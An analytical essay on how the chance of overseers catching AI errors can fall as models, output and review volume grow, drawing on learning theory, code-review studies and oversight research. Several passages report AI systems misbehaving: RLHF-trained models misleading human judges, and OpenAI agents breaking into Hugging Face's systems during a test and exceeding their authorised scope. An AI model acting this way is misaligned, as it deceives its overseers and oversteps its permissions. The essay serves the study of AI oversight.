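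In these two papers the chances stay fixed during a run, but in *Online learning with Erdős-Rényi side-observation graphs* (Kocák, Neu and Valko, 2026, a result from 2016) the chance can change in every round. The learner always sees the loss of the option it chose, and sees each of the other losses with probability r_t in round t. With N options and T rounds, the regret is at most of order √(Σ1/r_t × log N), where the sum runs over the rounds. If r_t is 1/√t, this bound grows as T^(3/4), which is sublinear. If r_t is 1/t, the sum is about T²/2, so the bound grows in proportion to T.

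Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover either case when N is fixed and the run is long, because it requires r_t to stay above log T/(2N − 2), as *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) also records. With ten options and a million rounds, r_t must be at least 77% throughout. Because this learner always sees its own loss, it can still learn without the other observations.

But 1/t falls too fast if the learner's own loss is hidden as well. Consider two options that do equally well in the first half of a run of T rounds. In the second half, one of them, picked at random, is always right and the other is always wrong. If all feedback in round t arrives with probability 1/t, the learner has a 50% chance of getting no feedback in the second half. In that case it can only guess, and on average it is wrong in half of those rounds. Its expected regret is therefore at least T/8, whatever algorithm it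 uses.

This result differs from the earlier table, where a learner facing chances of 1/i eventually received all ten corrections, because Littlestone's learner looks for one rule that stays correct forever. A report in the first week eliminates wrong rules permanently, so long gaps between reports do no harm once the learner is using the right rule. In the example with two options, everything worth learning happens late. An AI model whose tasks keep changing is closer to that example, so it needs enough of its errors caught in each new period, which detection probabilities that sum to infinity don't guarantee.

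*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) replaces random feedback with a fixed budget. The learner decides which of several language models should handle each prompt, and can ask for feedback in at most m of the T rounds. By asking at regular intervals, it can achieve a regret of order T√(d/m), where d is the number of features describing each prompt. To halve the regret, the learner needs four times as much feedback. If m stays at 100 while T grows, the regret grows in proportion to T.

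The same paper shows that feedback can also be spent on the wrong prompts. A simple version of the algorithm asks only about the current prompt, and an opponent can make the prompts it asks about unrelated to the rest. The learner then uses its whole budget and still has linear regret. A code-writing model could have the same problem if its reviewer reads only the changes she finds easy to follow, even if she reads many of them.

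### Why giving rare catches more weight does not help

Statisticians have a standard way to correct for missing observations. If an auditor checks one output in 100, she counts each error she finds as 100 errors. Ghari and Shen (2021) use the same method in *Online Learning with Uncertain Feedback Graphs*. Their algorithm divides each observed loss by q, the probability of observing it, and counts every unobserved loss as zero. For an error with a loss of 1, the estimate is 1/q with probability q and 0 otherwise. Its average is exactly 1, so the method has no systematic bias.

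Its drawback is its variance of 1/q − 1, which is 1 at q = 1/2 and 99 at q = 1/100. If observations are independent, the variances add over the run. Suppose an overseer uses this method to estimate the total number of errors in a run where the learner makes 10,000. The table gives the standard deviation of her estimate as a share of the true total.

| Chance of observing the t-th error | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
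|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1% |
| 1/√t | 8% |
| 1/t | 71% |
| 1/t² | about 5,800% |

For the first two schedules, a longer run makes the estimate more accurate. At 1/t, the standard deviation stays near 71% of the total however long the run lasts. Reweighting makes each report count for more, but it can't supply the missing reports. When the chances are small, the standard deviation is close to √(Σ1/q_t), the same expression as in the bound by Kocák and colleagues, which also reaches the order of T when the chance falls as 1/t.

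Reweighting also does little to help a learner like the majority algorithm, because a report eliminates the same rules whether it counts once or a hundred times.

The method also requires the learner to know q. When the chances are unknown, Ghari and Shen have the learner try every option a set number of times and count how often a loss appears. This works because the learner can tell when an observation is missing. An overseer can know how often she inspects, since she can draw her sample at random. But without the ground truth, she can't count the errors she inspected and failed to recognise.

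### Exploration and cooling

Two older theorems also depend on whether a series of shrinking chances has an infinite sum. The first concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. If the agent always takes the action that looks best so far, it may never discover a better one, but if it keeps trying actions at random, it never settles on the best behaviour.

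Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, give conditions under which an agent can keep trying every action while choosing at random less and less often. On the n-th visit to a situation, the agent picks an action at random with probability c/n, where c is between 0 and 1, and otherwise takes the one that looks best. With m actions available, each has a chance of at least c/(mn), and these chances add up to infinity. The agent therefore tries every action infinitely often, even though the share of random choices falls to zero. The proof uses the conditional form of the Borel–Cantelli lemma because each choice affects what the agent learns and therefore what it chooses later. With c/n² in place of c/n, an action that never looked best would be tried only finitely many times, and the agent might never correct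 an estimate of it that was too low.

The schedule depends on how many times the agent has visited each situation, not on the time since the start. This avoids the problem with the flaw that appeared only in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the agent keeps exploring a situation at a high rate until it has been there often. An overseer could copy the idea by setting a separate inspection rate for each kind of task. Even so, the agent explores very little. With two actions and c = 1/2, it would try an action that never looks best fewer than four times, on average, in a million visits.

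The second theorem concerns *simulated annealing*, a method of searching for the solution that minimises a given quantity. The search moves from one candidate solution to a neighbouring one. It always accepts a better solution, and it sometimes accepts a worse one so that it can escape a local minimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A setting called the temperature controls how often it accepts a worse solution, and the temperature falls as the search goes on. If the temperature falls too fast, the search can stay trapped in a local minimum.

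Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, found exactly how fast the temperature can fall if the search is still to settle on a best solution. Let the temperature at step t be c/log(1 + t), and let d be the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't a best solution, which is roughly how much worse a solution the search must accept to escape it. The probability that the search is at a best solution tends to 1 if and only if c is at least d. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain the result by treating the search as making endless attempts to escape, each with a probability of success of about e^(−d/temperature). Under this cooling schedule, that probability is 1/(1 + t)^(d/c). The sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite exactly when d/c is at most 1, which is Hajek's condition.

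In both theorems the designer chooses how fast the chance falls, and can slow it down if the theory requires it. An overseer whose understanding is falling behind cannot choose this rate, though she may control how much she inspects.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis also warn against relying on such limits in practice. The constants in the convergence results are often larger than the number of possible solutions, so the theory can't show that annealing beats checking every solution. Practitioners tend to ignore Hajek's condition. In one large set of experiments they review, the temperature fell by a constant factor at each step, which makes the chances of escape add up to a finite number. The method still beat the best traditional techniques by up to about 5% at dividing a network into two parts, though a specialised algorithm consistently beat it at finding the shortest round trip through a set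 of cities. A search that gets stuck can still be useful, because the user keeps the best solution found and then turns the search off, whereas a learner with an uncaught flaw stays in use and keeps making the mistake.

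## Does it matter what makes the chance of detection fall?

The same sequence of falling chances can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what triggers each drop. Suppose the chance of detection starts at 1 and halves with each drop. If it drops only when the overseer catches a mistake, she will catch every flaw that keeps recurring. If it drops with every mistake, or with every new model a developer releases, she may miss some flaws for good.

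### When only corrections lower the chance

Suppose a code-writing model improves only when its reviewer reports an error, and each correction halves her chance of spotting the errors that remain. She is certain to catch the first mistake. Her chance is then 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 until she catches another, which takes two mistakes on average. At 1/4 she needs four on average, at 1/8 she needs eight, and ten corrections take an average of

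1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

mistakes, compared with ten if she caught every one. The last correction alone accounts for half of them. The total also varies a great deal from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 590.

Computer scientists have used this rule for decades to save memory. *Optimal Bounds for Approximate Counting* (Nelson and Yu, 2020) describes a counter that Morris devised in 1978 for a spellchecker, which had to keep thousands of counts at once. When the counter is at X, each new event raises it by one with probability 1/2^X, so a count of 10 stands for about 1,023 events. The reviewer's corrections follow the same rule as mistakes occur, so after a million mistakes she will have made about 20 corrections.

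In the earlier result, a flaw has some chance of escaping forever if the sum of the detection chances is finite. That sum has one term for each occurrence, not one for each correction, so it can be much larger than the sum of the ten chances from 1 down to 1/512, which is slightly less than 2. If the reviewer misses 300 mistakes in a row at a chance of 1/256, then 1/256 enters the sum 300 times. On average, it takes 256 mistakes for her to catch one at that chance, which adds 256 × 1/256 = 1 to cumulative detection. Each correction adds 1 on average, however low the chance has fallen, so ten corrections add 10. If she never made the next catch, 1/256 would be added forever and the sum would be infinite, so she is certain to make it.

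If her chance of catching a mistake instead halved with every mistake, her chances over all the mistakes would sum to 2, so she would catch two on average in an endless run. The probability of ten catches would be below one in ten trillion.

If p(k) is the chance of catching a mistake after k corrections and the learner needs M corrections, the expected number of mistakes is 1/p(0) + 1/p(1) + … + 1/p(M−1). This is finite as long as no correction brings the chance to zero, but it can be very large. If each correction halves the chance, a learner that needs 20 corrections makes over a million mistakes on average. The formula also assumes that corrections don't create new flaws. If they did, the reviewer might never finish.

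A reviewer's catch rate can fall in this way even if no flaw becomes harder to see. Suppose a learner starts with ten flaws, and the reviewer's chances of recognising them each time they cause a mistake are fixed at 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/512. She tends to remove the obvious flaws first, so she catches a smaller and smaller share of the mistakes the learner still makes. A flaw she has chance p of recognising causes 1/p mistakes on average by the time she catches it, so the expected total is again 1,023.

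### When the chance falls with time

A learner may also improve whether or not anyone catches its errors, because its developer gives it more data, more computing power or a new kind of training. In the previous case, a miss let one more mistake through, but the reviewer had the same chance of catching the flaw on her next attempt. Here, her chance falls while she is still missing the flaw.

Suppose a flaw survives from each release of a model to the next and appears 100 times per release. A reviewer has a 1% chance of catching each occurrence in the first release, and that chance halves with every new release. On average, she would catch one occurrence in the first release, half of one in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on, for a total of 2 across all releases. The flaw therefore has about a 13% chance of never being caught. If she hasn't caught it after five releases, her chance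 of ever catching it is 6%. If her chance per occurrence had stayed at 1%, the flaw would have had less than a 1% chance of going uncaught through those five releases.

Heavier use of the model could make up for the falling chance of detection. If the flaw appeared twice as often with each release, every release would add 1 to cumulative detection, and the reviewer would eventually catch the flaw. But by the tenth release, the flaw would cause 51,200 mistakes per release.

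Real learners probably improve in both ways, and the two kinds of decline make each other much worse. Suppose the chance of catching the t-th mistake is 1/t, halved for each correction already made. In theory the reviewer still makes all ten corrections, because her chances of catching each mistake add up to infinity at every stage. But after nine corrections, her chance of catching the t-th mistake is only 1/(512t). For her to have an even chance of making the tenth correction, the total number of mistakes so far would have to grow by a factor of 2^512, or about 10^154.

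### When output outgrows review

The reviewer may understand the code as well as ever but have time to read only a shrinking share of it. Suppose she reads 1,000 randomly chosen changes a year. The model writes 10,000 changes in the first year and doubles its output every year. It makes the 365-day error in 0.12% of its changes. It also makes a payroll error, but only in the one change a month that updates the payroll code, however much other code it writes.

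| Year | Changes written | Share she reads | 365-day errors she reads | Payroll errors she reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 5% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 1.25% | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| All years | no limit | falls to 0 | no limit | 2.4 |

For the 365-day error, the growth in output cancels out the fall in the share the reviewer reads. She comes across the error 1.2 times a year on average, so if she has a steady chance of recognising it, she will eventually catch it. The payroll error may escape. Even if she recognises it whenever she reads it, there is about an 8% chance that she never opens a change containing it. If she recognises it only half the time, its chance of escaping is about 30%. It can escape because output doubles. If output grew by a constant 10,000 changes a year, her share would fall as 1/t and she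 would eventually catch the payroll error too.

The harm grows even though the number of inspections stays the same. The model makes ten 365-day errors for each one she reads in the first year, and eighty for each one in the fourth.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the share that people reviewed fell by about a quarter. If both figures cover roughly the same period, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before. They would therefore have encountered a flaw more often if it appeared in a fixed share of the code. If it appeared a fixed number of times a month, they would have encountered it about a quarter less often, and its chance of being in a change that drew a written comment would have fallen by almost half.

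Careful review at this company behaved much like a fixed capacity. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

None of this showed up clearly in the company's measures of quality. The share of changes that developers merged into the product fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of reversals stayed about flat. After merging AI-labelled code, authors did more work overall, but not disproportionately more bug fixing. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the merge rate means little once review has become lenient or automatic, and that these measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

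Open-source projects show a different pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares code changes from 224 organisations that develop AI in early 2024 and in the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no detectable sign of AI use, but human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for those changes and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools, the share reviewed fell from about half to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout.

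Output per contributor nearly tripled while comments per line roughly halved, which is consistent with reviewers spreading limited attention over more code. Comments are a rough proxy for attention, though, because a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it.

Volume can also lower the chance that a reviewer recognises an error in a change they open. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites studies in which large changes made reviewers worse at detecting defects and time pressure led them to inspect hastily. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports developers saying that the size and number of AI-written changes strain their attention and lead to shallow or missed reviews. The developers in its survey, however, did not report a significant change in the avoidable quality problems that authors leave for reviewers.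 If recognition falls as volume grows, the 1.2 inspections a year in the table become less likely to catch an error each year, and even the 365-day error could escape.

The table also relies on the reviewer choosing changes at random. Late in the period that He and colleagues studied, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. If a flaw appears mainly in those changes, human reviewers may never see it, however many others they read. Automated reviewers can inspect every change, but they still have to recognise the error.

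### When the learner also makes fewer errors

In the cases so far, the learner keeps making mistakes at least as often as before. A better learner should make them less often. If its error rate falls fast enough that the chances of an error in each round have a finite sum, then by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma it makes only finitely many mistakes with probability 1, even if the overseer misses all of them.

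Learning theory gives some idea of when to expect this. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, study a learner that receives n examples with the right answers, all drawn independently from the same source, and is then tested on a new one. Apart from trivial cases, they prove that every collection of rules falls into one of three groups, according to the best error rate that a learner can guarantee as n grows:

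- **Exponential.** The error rate falls like e^(−n), which has a finite sum. Every finite collection of three or more rules belongs here. With 1,024 rules, the chance that a rule with an error rate of 10% or more fits 100 examples by luck is below 3%.
- **Linear.** The error rate falls like 1/n. An example is learning the point on a scale where the right answer changes from no to yes. A chance of exactly 1/n has an infinite sum, so the mistakes never stop, but a learner would make only about 14 in its first million rounds.
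- **Arbitrarily slow.** The error rate falls to zero, but nobody can say in advance how quickly.

The learning method also matters. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) covers the standard method, which is to pick a rule that fits the examples so far, and shows that one further rate is possible, log(n)/n. At exactly that rate, a learner would make about 95 mistakes in a million rounds.

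All these results assume that the learner sees the right answer to every example. A learner that is told only about the mistakes its overseer catches has fewer examples to learn from, and its error rate may stop falling when the overseer stops catching mistakes. A falling error rate makes up for poor oversight only if the improvement comes from something other than the overseer's corrections.

Rarer errors also give the overseer fewer chances to find their cause. Suppose a flaw appears in round t with probability 1/t, starting from the second round, and the overseer has a one-in-five chance of catching it each time it appears. Within a hundred rounds, she would almost certainly catch a flaw that appeared in every round, but this one has about a 7% chance of going uncaught for a million. If her chance of catching it when it appears also falls as 1/t, the chance of a catch in round t is 1/t²,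 and there is a 50% chance that she never catches it. An uncaught flaw keeps causing mistakes indefinitely, though on average only about 13 in the first million rounds. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each mistake does.

Bodkin and colleagues give similar arithmetic for their proposed audits, in which independent auditors question AI researchers to test whether they understand work that AI helped to produce. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance, and by the same formula they need 459 if one in a hundred would fail. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors look for warning signs when failures are rare, instead of relying on random selection alone.

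When the error rates have a finite sum, a flaw can go uncaught forever without preventing convergence. The flaw causes a few mistakes, the overseer catches none of them, and the learner never makes that error again.

### Which case fits successive AI models?

Successive AI models seem to combine all four kinds of decline, but a chance of detection that falls with time probably fits them best. Developers use the failures they catch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then built a new test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0% of the time. OpenAI added in a later revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed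 failures does not establish reliability across settings.

But developers don't wait for overseers to catch the flaws of old models before building new ones. If a learner could improve only through errors that people reported, a decline in detection would slow the learner too and limit how far ahead it could get. Developers have other ways to improve a model, and they increasingly use AI to do it. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, and they point out that a human has to supervise and approve this work but doesn't have to understand it. The growing volume of work adds to the problem. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

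Falling error rates offset some of this. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model presents false statements as fact, was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for Sol. The same tests found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, so errors may be getting both rarer and harder to catch. The total number of errors can also rise while the rate falls. If use of the model grew 3.1-fold, as the volume of code did at the company that He and colleagues studied, false statements would increase by about 7%. The total over all future models would stay finite only if the error rate fell sufficiently faster than use grew. Two models are too few to show whether that is happening.

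Much also depends on whether flaws survive from one model to the next. New training may remove an old flaw before anyone catches it, and may introduce new ones that are harder to catch. A flaw that lasts for only one release can't go uncaught forever, but it can go uncaught for as long as that model is in use. Flaws are most likely to persist in the tools, data and training methods that developers reuse. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in this kind of research work are costly to fix once they spread into trained models, and may be undetectable.

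It is hard to tell from records of ordinary use why the chance of detection fell. A study by He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models on developers' output from the effect of growing experience with AI tools. As a check, they added a fake release to their analysis in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and they estimated as large an effect for it as for the real releases. A study of falling detection would have the same problem, because new models, higher volume and changes in how people review tend to come at the same time.

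A developer could make the decline depend on corrections again by holding back the next step until its overseers have caught up. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would do something like this, since a developer would have to pause any work that its own researchers can't explain until they can. Nobody has tried these audits yet.

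## Do overseers catch fewer errors as AI systems become more capable?

Nobody seems to have published a trial that counts the errors the same reviewers catch in the work of increasingly strong AI models. The evidence that detection falls consists of arguments and experiments that each test one possible cause. The evidence against a fall is that developers get mostly good results from current oversight methods, and that there are signs that stronger models also make better reviewers.

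### What the learner knew and the overseer did not

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that an overseer who is more capable than a learner still cannot always judge what it produces, and he called this problem *informed oversight*. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, considers a weak learner that tries to maximise a reward set by a strong overseer. The reward encourages good work only if it accurately estimates the work's value given everything the learner knows. But the learner may have thought of something while working that the overseer has not.

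One of the entry's examples is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The learner solves it but hands in only some of the squares. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of her solutions don't match those squares, so she can't tell whether the squares belong to any full solution. The learner can fix this by showing her the rest of its answer. Other cases are harder because no short proof can show that nothing is wrong. For example, a single failing input proves that a program has a bug, but a reviewer who finds no failing input has proved very little.

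An honest error can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the code-writing model misreads an insurance contract's clause about the length of the year and writes its premium function accordingly. If the reviewer sees only the finished function, she can't tell that it contradicts the contract, even if she knows far more about insurance than the model does. Arbital discusses letting the overseer see the learner's thoughts as well as its output, but this works only if she can understand how the learner thinks.

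This argument applies to overseers of any ability, so it doesn't by itself imply that detection gets worse over time. For detection to get worse, the gap between what the learner used and what the overseer can check has to widen. Bowkis and colleagues propose several causes of this widening, and a learner that tried to deceive its overseer could make all of them worse.

### Training for approval

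Developers often train models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

Because this training mainly removes the errors that raters notice, it can lower the catch rate even if it makes no error harder to see. Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. She catches 58 of the 100. Training then removes 54 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. She now catches only about 9 of the remaining 46, or 20%. But she also misses fewer errors, about 37 instead of 42, so the reviewed work is slightly better.

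Training may also make the remaining errors more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. The training raised their approval without reliably making the answers more correct, and it made their judgments less accurate. On reading questions, the share of answers they misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. On programming problems, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems.

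Two comparisons in the study suggest that the choice of reward affects how often people err. When training used a general-purpose reward, people's error rate on the reading questions rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, about half the increase seen with a reward built for the reading task. A model trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often when it was wrong.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* disputes the study's main claim that the misleading behaviour was an unintended result of RLHF. If the experimental set-up produced the behaviour, the study is weaker evidence about ordinary commercial training. The study also compares a single model before and after training, so it shows that overseers can catch fewer errors even when a model hasn't become more capable, but doesn't establish that detection falls as capability rises.

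Approval training may make errors harder to see by making models sound more confident. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2024) varied the assertiveness of a model's outputs and found that this skewed the rate of factual errors people perceived. They also offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback disproportionately increases assertiveness.

### Mistakes that people would not make

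Experienced reviewers know where people tend to go wrong, but this knowledge may not carry over to AI models. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that builds a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test can learn the test's purpose from the file name. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it, although anyone who noticed it could correct it in seconds.

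In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Yin Li (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Li had asked three older models to find and fix their own mistakes on 500 school mathematics problems each.

| Model | Answers correct | Errors | Own errors recognised | Errors fixed in one attempt | Errors left after up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 24 |
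| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 58 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 54 |

DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, fixed the smallest share of its errors. About 77% of its errors came from faulty logic or misunderstanding the problem, while 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation mistakes, which are easier to correct on a second look.

This is weak evidence for a general trend. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true rate of one-attempt fixes could plausibly be between 6% and 35%, a range that includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors. DeepSeek's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so it may have classified only some of its errors.

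The recognition rates don't follow the models' strength. They are also hard to interpret, because Li asked the models to judge only their wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 may have recognised 82% of its errors because it understood them, or because it calls most solutions wrong when asked. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate Youden's J. And since each model reviewed itself, the experiment doesn't show how a fixed overseer copes with an improving learner.

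OpenAI's code reviewer found known bugs less often in Codex's code than in human code, which is a more direct comparison of human and AI errors. But the reviewer was also a model, so its results may not apply to human reviewers.

### Arguments that are too hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success, and hard to supervise if people make systematic errors when judging the results. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it even if they can't state the rule. Deciding what an experiment implies about the safety of a future AI system is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

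The paper cites the luminiferous aether as an example of a mistaken judgement that experts shared for a long time. Most nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through this substance, until experiments showed they were wrong. Physicists can often run such tests, but a developer can't safely release a powerful AI system just to find out whether it is dangerous.

As AI agents take over more of the research, it becomes harder for people to oversee. At first, agents run experiments and people decide what the results mean. Later, agents may devise the measures of safety and combine the evidence into an overall assessment, perhaps using concepts their reviewers don't share. A flaw in one of those measures would affect all the later research that relies on it.

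Some errors would escape even a reviewer who understood every paper. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. If the papers all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance rises to 20%. The reviewer may find no fault in any of the papers, because the mistake is in counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

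Much of this concerns future systems. Current models make serious errors in research, including persuasive but false mathematical proofs, but Bowkis and colleagues say that many of these are still relatively easy to catch. They expect detection to get harder partly because people will give agents tasks that are harder to verify. So the chance of catching an error could fall even if reviewers remained as good at checking the old tasks.

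### Deferring to a system that is usually right

A reviewer may also miss errors because she trusts the system too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. This bias may get worse as the learner improves, because the reviewer has more reason to trust its answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people judge a model they know is right most of the time. In the first of two studies, 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer, recorded in advance, was right for exactly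 three of each participant's four.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's recorded answer.

According to the published figures, each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly, a catch rate of about 38%. To reach 71% overall, participants must also have failed to give the right answer on about 18% of the questions that the model had got right. If every such failure counts as a false alarm, Youden's J is about 0.2. Even this is a generous measure of how well participants caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 cases, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer from what the model told them, or both.

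In one variation, half the participants first read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. They did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Telling participants about a possible bonus for good questioning made no significant difference. In the second study, participants checked longer answers by searching online, some with research guidance from GPT-4. With or without that guidance, they became more confident in the model's answers afterwards, even when those answers were wrong.

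The arithmetic of overruling a model gets harder as the model improves. Suppose a reviewer overrules a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones on two-choice questions. If the model is right with probability a, overruling it improves overall accuracy only if

c / f > a / (1 − a)

For a model that is right 75% of the time, c must be more than three times f for the reviewer to improve the results. The participants' c was about twice their f. The ratio must exceed 19 for a model that is right 95% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A reviewer whose judgement stayed the same could therefore go from improving the results to making them worse as the model improved. This matters less if a flag only leads to a closer look, because a false alarm then takes up time without replacing a correct answer.

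An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People who consulted a model on difficult questions did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, so it should work less well as models improve.

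Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a review of 106 experiments. People and AI systems together did better than either alone when the people were better than the system, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, though this did not hold for the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone.

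Khan and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the effect of a model's strength. In one of their set-ups, a model argued for one answer, right or wrong, that the researchers had assigned to it, and a judge decided whether to believe it. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger models and were less accurate as a result. But a strong model told to defend a wrong answer may be more persuasive than one that makes an honest mistake, and strong models will be wrong far less often when they choose their own answers.

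AI assistance can also affect how well people find each other's errors. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science findings and looked for coding errors. Teams without AI and teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced similar shares of the results (94% and 91%), but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. Teams that let ChatGPT lead the work reproduced only 37% of the results and found fewer errors of every kind.

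Because the assignment was random, differences in the researchers' skills are unlikely to explain the result. The abstract doesn't explain why assisted teams found fewer major errors, though deference to the AI is one possibility. People had written the papers under review, so the experiment tested a tool for overseers rather than oversight of a stronger learner. Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led teams' results as a lower bound on what AI can do.

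### Losing the skill to check

A skilled reviewer can start deferring to an AI system at once, but losing the skill would take longer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that people stay able to judge work by doing that work themselves, and that AI systems are taking away this practice. Its example is a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing her own, and who may eventually fail to notice that an important clause is missing.

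If this is right, the capability gap can grow both because the learner improves and because the overseer gets worse. Replacing the learner with a weaker model wouldn't restore the overseer's lost skill, and new overseers might never acquire it.

The World Economic Forum article offers little direct evidence that reviewers lose skill. Its main statistic comes from flight-simulator studies, in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system had failed and they had the information needed to notice. That is evidence of automation bias, since the pilots could have checked the information and did not. To show a loss of skill, a study would have to test reviewers without AI before and after a long period of using it. The article also notes that Anthropic's research on AI use does not predict widespread loss of skill.

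Even experts who keep their skills may still miss errors. The article cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% in 2026. An expert reviewing that model's answers would get many of the questions wrong herself. She may still be able to catch errors, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it, but she can no longer rely on comparing the model's answer with her own.

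### Evidence that oversight still works

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Bowkis and colleagues also work, has published a more favourable account of current oversight. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of the research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems. Developers use these techniques to watch what models do, read the reasoning they write out, test their behaviour and examine their internal computations.

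Written reasoning helps with informed oversight because it lets the overseer see some of what the learner considered. If the code-writing model writes that the contract assumes a 365-day year, a reviewer who knows the contract can spot the mistake before she reads any code. Written reasoning helps less if the model has learned the wrong rule and applies it without comment. Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, says in a personal introduction that problems a model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch. His examples are hidden behaviours such as backdoors, but models are also unaware of many of their honest errors.

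The report defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. Taylor and colleagues point out that this is a weaker aim than that of scalable oversight. An overseer could detect most misbehaviour and still fail to notice that a difficult piece of research is wrong.

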